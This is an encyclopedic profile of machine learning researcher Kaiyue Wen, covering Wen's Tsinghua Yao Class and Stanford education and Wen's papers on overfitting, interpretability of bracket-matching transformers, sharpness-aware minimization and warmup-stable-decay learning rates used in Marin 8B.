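# Kaiyue Wen: education, research and present role

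## From Tsinghua's Yao Class to a Stanford PhD

Kaiyue Wen is a machine learning researcher and a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University, advised by Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang. Wen's papers mostly study how neural networks learn, including the mathematics of training, what a given network design can and cannot compute, and which methods train large language models most efficiently. Wen's home page, which was still online in May 2026, lists Wen as a second-year student. In October 2026, the latest version of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method called Hyperball, still listed Stanford as Wen's affiliation. Based on an autumn 2024 start, Wen would have been in the third year of the PhD by then.

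### The Yao Class

Wen earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing between September 2020 and July 2024, according to Wen's CV, as a member of the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate programme in computer science. The class is named after Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2000. Yao joined Tsinghua in 2004 and founded the class in 2005. Tsinghua's chronology gives its first name as the "Microsoft Special Pilot CS Class", which is presumably why Wen's home page uses the name "Yao's pilot class". The programme now belongs to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which Tsinghua opened in 2011 under Yao's direction for research in computer science, artificial intelligence and quantum information.

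Yao designed the curriculum after teaching at MIT, Stanford and Princeton. Lecturers teach the specialist courses in English, and every student spends part of the degree at a university abroad, according to Tsinghua University's *Yao Class* page. Since August 2022, students have been able to choose from three tracks, one for each of the institute's fields, according to the university's admissions guide, *清华大学 2023 年“姚班”报考指南* (2023). Wen entered two years before this change.

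Undergraduate research is a large part of the programme. According to the institute's annual report, Tsinghua University's *交叉信息院 2023 年报*, the Yao Class had 587 graduates by the end of 2023, nearly nine in ten of whom went on to further study. Its students had published 485 papers as undergraduates, less than one per graduate. DBLP's *Kaiyue Wen*, a page in the computer science bibliography, lists six conference papers by Wen up to the same date, all with co-authors. In September 2023 Wen received a silver medal in the Yao Award, which the institute gives to third-year students for their studies, research and other activities. The annual report names Wen as one of two among that year's 17 winners who also won research funding for young students from the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

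### Research before the PhD

Wen began research in the summer after the first year at Tsinghua. According to the dates in an earlier version of Wen's CV, Xiaozhi Wang and Zhiyuan Liu of the university's language processing group supervised a project on single neurons in language models from August 2021 to April 2022. The project led to a paper on "skill neurons". From June to September 2022, Wen worked with Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma at Stanford on sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that guides a network towards parameter values where small changes do little harm to its performance. Ma thus supervised Wen two years before the PhD began.

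Between February and May 2023, Wen worked under Andrej Risteski of Carnegie Mellon University on transformers that learn to match brackets. The timing fits the "spring research" period, when some third-year Yao Class students join laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere. Wen also names Jingzhao Zhang and Yuhao Wang as undergraduate advisers, and each co-wrote a paper described below.

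Wen started a PhD at Stanford in 2024, with a Stanford Graduate Fellowship from September, and is expected to finish in July 2029. Wen's first paper with Percy Liang, on learning rates, appeared in October 2024. Most of Wen's pretraining research since then has been part of Marin, an open project that trains language models in public.

### How a neural network learns

Nearly all of this work relies on a few ideas about training. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, and training corrects them in small steps.

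Each correction needs a measure of error, and the loss is that measure: a single number that training tries to lower. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next in the text. The gradient is then a list of slopes, one for each weight, recording how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving every weight slightly against its slope brings the loss down. The plainest version of this step appears in a paper on image recognition and memorisation by Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), *Benign Overfitting in Classification*:

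w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℓ(w(t); x(t), y(t))

Here w(t) is the weights at step t, x(t) is one training example, y(t) is its correct label, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that example. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2.0, its slope is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 1.7. Training is slow when the learning rate is very small, but a very large one makes the weights overshoot, and the loss can go up.

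An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The formula above is one such rule, stochastic gradient descent. Language models usually need something more elaborate, such as AdamW, which averages gradients over many steps and rescales them weight by weight. AdamW also applies weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at every step. In the Hyperball paper Wen and colleagues put all of these parts into one line:

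W(t+1) = (1 − η λ) W(t) − η u(t)

W is now a matrix of weights, u is the update the optimizer computes from the gradients, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η at 0.01 and λ at 0.1, the bracket equals 0.999, so every weight shrinks by 0.1% before the optimizer applies the update. Much of Wen's research since 2024 concerns how to choose η, λ and u, and how the three interact.

The network is usually a transformer, the design behind current language models. It is a stack of layers, each combining attention with a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions in a text. In "The keys that Anna lost were on the table", for example, the calculation at "were" has to draw on "keys" to get the plural right. The attention pattern is the table of numbers that sets how much each position draws on each earlier one. People often call these numbers weights too, but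 the model computes them anew for every text, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model only predicts the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers then adapt the model to particular uses, such as answering questions, in shorter stages called fine-tuning.

### Work outside the three main lines

Two of Wen's undergraduate papers show this machinery at work on problems other than language.

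The 2022 paper, on which Wen and Jiaye Teng are joint first authors, is about overfitting. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples, mistakes included, and then does worse on new ones. Large networks often memorise everything and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Wen and colleagues found that whether overfitting is benign depends on the data. A ResNet, a standard image recognition network, could fit every picture in the small CIFAR10 collection without doing worse on new pictures. On the much larger ImageNet, they trained a ResNet for 500 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, and the network performed best in the middle of the run.

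Their explanation combines wrong labels in the data with a network that has only moderately more parameters than there are examples. ImageNet has about a million images and a ResNet about ten million parameters, while earlier theory had mostly assumed a much wider gap. They analysed a simple linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, keeping the ratio of parameters to examples fixed above one. If all the labels are right, the error on new data falls towards zero as the amount of data grows, but if a fixed share is wrong, the error of the fully trained classifier stays above some positive level however much data there is. Stopping the training early avoids this problem.

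Experiments with real networks gave similar results. With some CIFAR10 labels flipped at random, accuracy on new images rose and then fell sharply, and widening the network reduced the drop. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so applying the account to ImageNet, where mislabelled pictures are common, is well supported but still an extrapolation.

In the other paper, *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) attacked learning parity with noise, a problem on which cryptographers have built several encryption and authentication schemes. An attacker tries to recover a secret string of n bits. The attacker sees many random selections of positions in the string and is told whether the bits in each selection add up to an odd or an even number, but each answer is wrong with probability τ. At τ = 0.498, one of the values in the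 paper, the answers are barely better than coin flips.

Joint first authors Haozhe Jiang and Wen, together with Yilei Chen, trained small two-layer networks to predict the reports. A network that has learned the pattern can supply answers with far less noise, and ordinary algebra then recovers the secret. For 26 bits at τ = 0.498, the method took 66 minutes on eight GPUs. In earlier experiments by other researchers, a classical algorithm took 3.12 days on 64 processor cores. The hardware differs, but the authors judged the costs to be similar.

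The advantage also depends heavily on the noise. With 20 bits and τ = 0.4, the classical algorithm took 0.4 seconds and the network took 39. At τ = 0.498, the classical algorithm took 6,407 seconds and the network took 730. The paper does not compare the network with more sophisticated classical decoders, so the network outperformed one established method in a narrow range, which is still uncommon for neural networks in this field.

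In *Publications*, Wen also lists a paper in the *Annals of Statistics*, written with Tengyao Wang and Yuhao Wang. The paper introduces a "residual permutation test" for whether one variable matters in a regression with many others.

In 2025 Wen co-authored several papers on the design and training of large models, though not as first author. The best known is *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), on which Wen is fifth of thirteen authors. Attention in a transformer runs in several parallel copies, or heads, and the team added a gate to the output of each head. The gate is a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the text, that can let the output through or reduce it. The team compared 30 variants, on models of up to 15 billion parameters and up to 3.5 trillion tokens of text. The gate consistently improved performance and made training more stable.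 It also reduced the "attention sink", in which a few positions, often just the first token, receive much of the attention regardless of the text's content.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose the paper as one of its four best of 2025. The selection committee expected the gate to be widely adopted, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models already used it. The committee also said that such work "is possible only with access to industrial scale computing resources", which helps explain the long list of authors.

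Three other papers date from that year. PaTH Attention, by Songlin Yang and colleagues, describes a way to represent the order of tokens inside attention using a running product of mathematical reflections. A paper by Zihan Qiu and colleagues deals with load balancing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks and work badly if some sit idle. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Jacob Springer and colleagues, reports that a longer pretraining run can leave a model that adapts less well afterwards.

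Author order is the easiest guide to Wen's share in the published work. Wen's name comes first on seven of the thirteen conference papers from 2022 to 2025 that DBLP listed as of its February 2026 update. The total of thirteen is slightly low because DBLP still listed gated attention and PaTH Attention as preprints. One of the seven is the benign overfitting paper, and the other six belong to the main lines of work on interpretability and on the theory of training and architectures.

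### Stated aims

Wen's stated long-term goal is to understand "the physics behind deep learning", a phrase the home page does not define, and Wen considers it essential to combine theory and experiment. The benign overfitting paper is a fair example of this approach. It starts from an odd result in a real network, analyzes a model simple enough for proofs, and then tests the proofs' predictions on real networks.

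Wen lists two current interests. One is pretraining, where in Wen's view researchers still disagree on basic choices such as the optimizer, the architecture and how settings should change as models grow. The other is reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying out solutions and receiving rewards for good ones. Wen reports being new to this subject and hopes to design systems in which several models train together. Wen does not list AI safety or AI governance among the interests on the page.

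## Why inspecting single parts of a transformer can mislead

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its answers. Two of Wen's undergraduate papers belong to this field. One found single neurons that carry a surprising amount of information about a task. But the other, a year later, argued that studying a transformer one part at a time can give a wrong idea of what the whole network does.

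### Single neurons that predict the answer

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), Xiaozhi Wang, Wen and colleagues studied neurons in RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. Wang and Wen contributed equally. A neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given text. The team adapted the model to each task by prompt tuning, which places a few trainable vectors in front of the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They then recorded each neuron's activation at those vectors.

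Their test of a neuron predicts that a film review is positive if the activation is above the neuron's average and negative if it is below, then measures the accuracy of those predictions. A neuron that is reliably wrong is just as informative as one that is reliably right, so the score is the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. On SST-2, a standard collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, the best single neuron scored 91.6%, while the whole tuned model scored 91.8%. The gap was wider when the task was to sort tweets into three classes. A small classifier using only the top neurons reached 56.0%, against 70.0% for the model.

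A neuron's activation could correlate with the right answer without contributing to it, so the team also added random noise to the activations. Noise in the most predictive neurons reduced accuracy much more than noise in randomly chosen ones. Neurons picked for one sentiment task also mattered more for other sentiment tasks than for unrelated ones. The neurons' predictive ability seems to come mostly from pretraining. With random vectors in place of tuned ones, the best neuron still scored 78.1% on SST-2, compared with 52.8% in a network that had never been trained.

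The experiments covered only one model, English text and classification tasks. They show that the answer can be read from certain neurons and that disturbing those neurons worsens the model's performance, but they don't show how the model gets from the words of a review to that answer.

### Brackets as a test case

Wen's next interpretability paper, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (NeurIPS 2023), is about when one part of a network can reveal that kind of procedure. Wen was first author, with Yuchen Li, Bingbin Liu and Andrej Risteski, and the paper resulted from Wen's spring at Carnegie Mellon. They call methods "myopic" if they examine individual components, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix.

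They chose a problem with a known solution. A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets, of one or more types, so "([])" belongs to it but "([)]" does not. A bounded Dyck language also limits how deeply the brackets may nest. A model that predicts the next bracket can open a new one unless it has reached the limit, but it can only close the most recent unclosed one. Programmers handle this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing it when it closes.

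Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier reported a similar pattern in trained transformers, where second-layer attention went mostly to the last unclosed bracket. This seems to explain how the network solves the task, because the network appears to be reading the top of a stack. Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski asked whether a transformer must attend this way to solve the task.

### The balance condition

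Their first theorem concerns a two-layer transformer with a "minimal" first layer, whose output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, each position adds up vectors from all earlier positions, weighted by attention. The transformer then normalizes the sum, which keeps only its direction, and a feed-forward network makes the prediction.

Theorem 1 gives a condition on the attention that is both necessary and sufficient for such a model to predict optimally on strings of any length. The condition is that every matched pair of brackets must cancel: whatever the second layer collects from a "[" has to be undone by what it collects from the matching "]". In terms of attention scores, the raw numbers from which a transformer computes its attention pattern, this becomes

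s(q, open) − s(q, close) = the same value for every q

Here "open" and "close" are the two partners in a pair, and q is the current position, a closing bracket that leaves at least one bracket open. The vectors collected from the partners do not change with q, but the attention that scales them does. The scaled vectors can cancel for every q only if the ratio of the two attention weights stays fixed, which a constant difference in scores guarantees.

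The proof works by inserting matched pairs. Take a string that starts with "(" and continues with n copies of "[]", and another that starts with "[" and continues in the same way. The first needs ")" to close and the second needs "]". Suppose each inserted pair fails to cancel and leaves a remainder r. If a and a′ are what the model collects from the two different opening brackets, the sums are

a + n r  and  a′ + n r

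As n grows, the direction of both sums gets closer to that of r. If r is a tenth the size of a, a thousand pairs produce a remainder a hundred times the size of a. After normalization, the feed-forward network receives almost the same input for both strings, so it cannot give them different answers. A model that is correct at every length must therefore have r = 0. The argument resembles the pumping lemma from formal language theory, which also works by repeating a piece of a string.

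The balance condition constrains each bracket only in relation to its partner, so many different attention patterns satisfy it. Stack-like attention satisfies it almost trivially, because brackets that have already closed receive hardly any attention. Uniform attention, which gives every earlier position an equal share, also satisfies it.

The string "([]" shows how that can work. Give each opening bracket a vector for its type and depth, and give its partner the negative of that vector. The "(" at depth 1 gets a, the "[" at depth 2 gets b, and the "]" gets −b. Uniform attention at the last position then produces

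(a + b − b) / 3 = a / 3

Normalization removes the factor of a third, and only the unmatched "(" remains. If several brackets are open, their vectors all remain in the sum, and the feed-forward network can pick out the deepest. This model solves the task perfectly, yet its second-layer attention pattern is completely flat. A researcher who saw only this pattern would probably conclude that the layer ignores the nesting.

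### Near-optimal models and shared matrices

No real model is perfect or reads strings of unlimited length, so Theorem 2 extends the result to models that come close to the best possible loss on strings of bounded length. These models must be approximately balanced. As before, a small remainder does little harm over a few pairs but builds up over many, so longer strings leave less room for imbalance.

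Theorem 3 is about weight matrices rather than brackets. It starts from a transformer with random weights that is much larger than the task needs. Pruning means setting some of those weights to zero. Given enough random numbers, some selection of them will add up to almost any target value, so pruning alone can, with high probability, turn the large network into a close copy of any given smaller transformer. This leaves so much freedom that two pruned networks can compute different functions and still have the same matrix at any one chosen place, which means that matrix isn't enough to tell which function the network computes.

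The theorem shows that such lookalikes are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because developers do not build models by pruning random networks.

### What training produced

The experiments address that gap, at least for attention patterns. Wen, Li and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. The models reached at least 97% accuracy. They trained each design from 40 random initializations and measured how much the second-layer attention patterns differed by summing the squared differences between corresponding entries.

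| Model | Average attention variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Constrained first layer | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

Standard models that solved the same task equally well had attention patterns that differed from each other nearly as much as random patterns do, and typical patterns did not match the stack. This is the paper's best evidence that the problem arises in practice as well as in theory.

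The 0.24 complicates the link between theory and experiment. Theorem 1 applies to models with a minimal first layer and allows them to differ widely, but the 40 runs with that constraint ended up close together. The large variation appeared in standard models, which the theorem does not cover. Theory and experiment therefore support the same conclusion, but for different models. The authors recognise that the architecture or the optimizer may favour some solutions over others, a subject Wen has studied further in work on the theory of training.

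The balance condition was also useful in practice. The authors added a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalizes a model when inserting matched pairs changes its output. Attention became more balanced, and accuracy improved on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, many times longer than any in training. So the theory identified a real feature of how these networks work, a relation between several parts that can't be seen by inspecting any one of them.

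### How far the claim reaches

The title is much broader than the results. The theorems show that a toy language has many solutions, some of which look nothing like a stack. They do not show that transformers are uninterpretable in general, or even that stack-like patterns are misleading when they occur. The authors say the results neither contradict research that follows whole circuits (groups of components working together) nor rule out interpretable patterns.

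Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found such a pattern in the closest later test, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, which cites the Dyck paper. They also trained transformers with two layers and one head, but on 20 to 40 bracket types nested 10 to 18 deep. In their main models, the second layer gave about 98% or more of its attention to the last unclosed bracket. On the harder versions of the task, blocking that connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about one. This intervention confirmed that the stack interpretation was right for these models.

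The two teams' tests differed in number of bracket types, depth and string length, which may explain why they saw different patterns, but neither team isolated the cause. Sharma and colleagues also found an exception to their own pattern in an additional training run, which reached comparable accuracy with the specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. In a small follow-up on matching verbs to subjects, one run in four also sent part of the information through the first layer.

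Their other main result partly supports the original warning. The team could read the nesting depth from the model's internal vectors, but deleting the directions that carried it barely affected the predictions. Someone who had shown only that depth was readable might have concluded that the model relied on it. The deletion test was also incomplete. When the team removed related directions from the inputs to the attention calculation, attention to the correct bracket dropped sharply, so the information probably played some part.

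Training can arrive at different methods for modular addition, as it can for brackets. Modular addition is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on circuit discovery, describes earlier findings that small changes to the training settings or the random start can lead networks to qualitatively different algorithms for this task.

### Whether one network has one explanation

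The Dyck experiments compared separately trained networks. Later researchers have asked a harder question: does a single trained network have only one correct explanation?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour without error, and each had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons represented. The team also tested two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention. Several explanations still fit the network, even though these tests went well beyond inspecting a single component.

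Tiny networks might be a special case, so in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used a standard task, identifying which of two named people receives something. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others cut, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Both scored 100%. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

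Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful but that none of them is *the* mechanism. They also argue that the alternatives are all active when the model runs normally, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing only the first circuit leaves most of the second intact, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

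If pruning a large random network can produce almost any function, as Theorem 3 of the Dyck paper suggests, then a search that prunes GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections may partly create the circuits it finds. The theorem does not apply directly, because GPT-2 is trained and the search removes connections instead of individual weights, but it is a good reason to want evidence from the intact model as well.

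In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) changed only a few neurons and left the rest of the model running. The work began from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz built similar two-step questions for three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, overwriting the neurons in each subset with their values from the question's first step.

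The full group usually changed the answer, and 12 random neurons never did. But a few neurons were often enough. Two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between high and low confidence after seeing some of the data.

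A separate experiment in the same paper is relevant to skill neurons. In a small model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But almost nothing changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their values from other capital questions. The neurons produced a nearly constant signal that the model needed but that was not about any particular city, even though the first result alone looked like strong evidence that they held knowledge about capitals. Wang, Wen and colleagues also compared selected neurons with random ones, and that comparison alone cannot rule out this possibility. One important difference is that their neurons responded differently to positive and negative texts.

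### How current methods differ

Few researchers now rely on a single attention picture. Typical studies trace how information moves through many components, then change those components to see whether the output changes as predicted. Some researchers have also returned to studying individual neurons, which many had replaced with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into more interpretable pieces. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of those features. Their method follows connected groups of neurons through the network, so it is not myopic in the Dyck paper's sense.

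Such methods avoid the problem of looking at parts in isolation, but researchers still have to make several choices. One is the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of models with up to 4 billion parameters, reports a trade-off between how consistent circuits are across examples of a task and how specific they are to that task. Circuits built from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were much more consistent than those built from neurons. Another choice is how closely a circuit has to match the model. With one of the search methods that Chen and colleagues tested, circuits from different runs overlapped far more when they had to reproduce the model's full range of predictions instead of just the right answer.

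Méloux and colleagues point out that when several explanations fit a model, someone who only wants to predict or steer it can accept any that works, while someone who wants to understand it may need stricter criteria. The choice of explanation matters more when a company submits one as evidence about its model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines that situation and finds that circuit evidence changes with analytic choices, even when all of those choices are defensible. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same computation.

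## Theory of training and of what architectures can compute

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, but some do much better than others on new data. As an undergraduate, Wen wrote two papers with Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li about which of these settings an optimizer reaches. Three later papers, all at ICLR 2025, cover how the learning rate should change over a long training run and what different architectures can compute or learn.

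### Sharpness-aware minimization

Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill towards a minimum. The sharpness of a minimum is how quickly the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from it, and a minimum with low sharpness is called flat. Networks in flat minima often generalize better, meaning they do better on new data. Pierre Foret and colleagues based a training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), on this pattern in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020).

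Each SAM step needs two gradients. The first gives the uphill direction, and SAM takes a trial step of fixed length ρ that way. It computes the second gradient at the trial point, then returns to the starting point and moves against that second gradient:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L( w(t) + ρ ∇L(w(t)) / ‖∇L(w(t))‖ )

L is the training loss and η is the learning rate. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the trial step ρ long. For a single weight w with loss w², the gradient is 2w, which is 1 at w = 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, the trial point is 0.6, where the gradient is 1.2. Using that gradient to update the original weight with η = 0.1 gives 0.38, whereas ordinary gradient descent would give 0.40.

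How this affects sharpness isn't obvious, because the original work involved three definitions of it. Foret and colleagues wanted to limit the largest rise in loss within distance ρ of the weights. Finding the worst direction takes a lot of computation, so they used the uphill direction instead. Their mathematical guarantee about new data relied on a third quantity, the average rise over random directions.

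In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) showed that the three definitions favour different minima. At a minimum, the loss curves upwards at different rates in different directions. The eigenvalues of a matrix called the Hessian are the curvatures along its main directions. For small ρ, the worst-direction definition favours minima where the largest eigenvalue is small, the average-direction definition favours those where the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace) is small, and the uphill definition favours those where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is small.

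Wen and colleagues proved that SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the sharpest direction, when it computes each gradient from all the training data (a full batch). When it uses one example at a time, it reduces the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 10 and 1, and another has 7 and 6. Full-batch SAM would tend towards the second, whose largest curvature is lower, and single-example SAM towards the first, whose sum is lower (11 against 13).

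The full-batch result is odd because the uphill definition that SAM was supposed to approximate implies the opposite. Near a minimum, the ordinary gradient becomes tiny, but the trial step still has length ρ. The weights therefore keep jumping across the minimum, increasingly along the direction of greatest curvature. Once the gradient lines up with that direction, the uphill direction is also the worst direction. The two approximations, each misleading alone, together give the intended effect. With a single example, the alignment is automatic because the loss on one perfectly fitted example curves in only one direction.

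The proofs require a very small learning rate and ρ, and minima that form a connected surface along which the weights can drift. Practitioners usually compute gradients from mini-batches of many examples, where the alignment can fail, and Wen and colleagues left that case open. Foret and colleagues had found that SAM's test accuracy improves as the batches get smaller, which would make sense if the average kind of sharpness matters more for new data.

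### Flat solutions that only memorize

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) next questioned the link between flatness and generalization. They used a task in which each input is a list of values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer networks on 100 examples of 30 values each, using SAM with one example at a time, and measured sharpness by the trace.

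| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a neuron's input, and the two kinds of normalization rescale the neurons' outputs. These small changes to a network produce three different cases. In the first two rows, flatness is enough, although the proof for batch normalization needs a very particular training set. SAM's solution there was readable because the first-layer weights for the two relevant inputs had norms of about 42, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

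With bias terms, a network can be as flat as possible without generalizing. One such network gives each training example its own neuron, active only for that example, and outputs zero for all other inputs. With 100 examples of 30 values each, it is right on 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another network, with four active neurons, is exactly as flat but computes the product correctly for every input, so sharpness can't distinguish the two. In the experiment, SAM reached a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution did much worse on new data.

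Wen and colleagues did not expect the result in the last row. Flat memorizing solutions exist there too, but SAM found a solution that generalized almost perfectly. Something besides low sharpness must be guiding SAM, and they did not identify what. The results rule out a general theory in which flatness alone explains why networks generalize, but they don't show how often SAM fails in practice, because the networks are tiny and the task is artificial.

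### The river valley

When Wen turned to language models, the practical question was how to set the learning rate. The usual choice was a cosine schedule, which raises the rate briefly at the start (the warmup) and then lowers it along a smooth curve until training ends. The developer has to decide in advance when that will be. If they later want to train for longer, the learning rate has already fallen, and comparing several training lengths requires a separate run for each.

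Hu and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2024, the warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD). After the warmup, the learning rate stays high and constant for as long as the developer likes. To get a finished model, the developer copies the current model and quickly lowers the copy's learning rate, while the main run can continue at the high rate. The loss stays above that of a cosine run for most of training, then drops sharply during the short decay and often ends up lower.

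Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explained this by picturing the loss landscape as a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the floor, but the randomness of the gradients also throws them from wall to wall, which adds to the loss and hides the progress. Lowering the rate removes the bouncing, and the loss falls to the level of the floor.

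For example, a valley might have wall curvature 1, gradient noise 1 across the valley and a floor that drops 0.01 per unit of distance. Training starts on the floor and runs for 10,000 steps.

| Learning rate | Loss gained along the floor | Excess loss from bouncing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The first column is the rate times the square of the slope times the number of steps. The second comes from the spread at which the noise balances the pull of the walls; for a rate η the excess loss is η / (4 − 2η). Until about step 2,600 the lower rate shows the lower loss, even though it has covered a tenth of the distance. If the fast run then drops its rate to 0.01 near the end, a few hundred steps are enough to remove most of the 0.026, and it keeps what it gained along the floor. (The theorem in the paper has ησ²/2 for each wall direction, where σ is the noise,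 which is about double the exact value for this simple valley. Both grow in proportion to the rate.)

The theorems cover gradient descent in a valley whose floor runs along the direction of least curvature. The version with noise also assumes that the valley is straight and that the noise acts only across it. Language model training is much messier, so the evidence from a real model is more interesting. The team trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and compared its weights after 20 and 25 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights first fell and then rose, like a cross-section of a valley. When the team lowered the learning rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss along the line fell smoothly all the way.

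Why would language produce such a landscape? Wen and colleagues suggest that it comes from differences in how predictable the next token is. In their toy language every city has its own distribution of residents' names. They proved that the sharpness of the loss for a city, at the best weights, is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of residents with a given name. This is close to 0 if nearly everyone is called Ken and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. Predictable facts would then lie along the floor and uncertain choices make up the walls. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on such data, lowering the rate helped more on the uncertain cities, but the correlation was only 0.388.

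### WSD-S and Marin 8B

If the decay also moves the weights along the floor, returning to the point before it wastes that progress. The team's variant, WSD-S, continues training from the decayed model and immediately raises the learning rate again. Producing models at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps, with a tenth of the time spent on decay, takes 50,000 steps in total with WSD-S and 53,750 with WSD, which discards the first two decays.

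The team tested this on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. The loss from one WSD-S run was never more than 0.006 higher than the loss from separate cosine runs for each length, which together would process 350 billion tokens. All methods used the same peak learning rate at each model size, so cosine might have done slightly better with a rate tuned for it. Repeating the cosine schedule within one run was worse, by 0.04 in loss on a model of 0.6 billion parameters. WSD-S had a small advantage over ordinary WSD with the same total compute, but did worse in the smallest comparison.

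Varying the length of the decay between 8% and 12% of the run made little difference, unless the decay began just after a spike in the loss, which raised the loss by about 0.02 in one test. The shape of the decay seems to matter. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, a 2025 study of the decay alone, found that performance varied substantially with shape and described the mechanism behind the drop in loss as still poorly understood.

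Wen announced in May 2025 that the open model Marin 8B had used WSD-S. According to Marin's retrospective, the run used WSD-S only for the first 2.7 trillion of roughly 12.75 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the total. The learning rate decayed for 1,000 of every 10,000 steps at first, and later for 2,000 of every 20,000. The team then moved to larger hardware and switched to plain WSD, tracking progress with a running average of the weights.

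Two later observations from the run fit the river valley theory well. First, the averaged weights had a lower loss than the current ones, by about 0.015 bits per byte on one test set, and this gap stayed steady while the learning rate was constant. The theory would predict a steady gap because averaging cancels out the bouncing. Second, after a long decay, the team had time to continue training, so it raised the rate tenfold over 2,000 steps. It expected a large spike in the loss. The loss jumped, but soon settled slightly below its level before the decay. The team had in effect done what WSD-S does, although the training data changed at the same time. Marin reused the 8B schedule for a 32-billion-parameter model and found that it mostly transferred, apart from a period of unstable loss.

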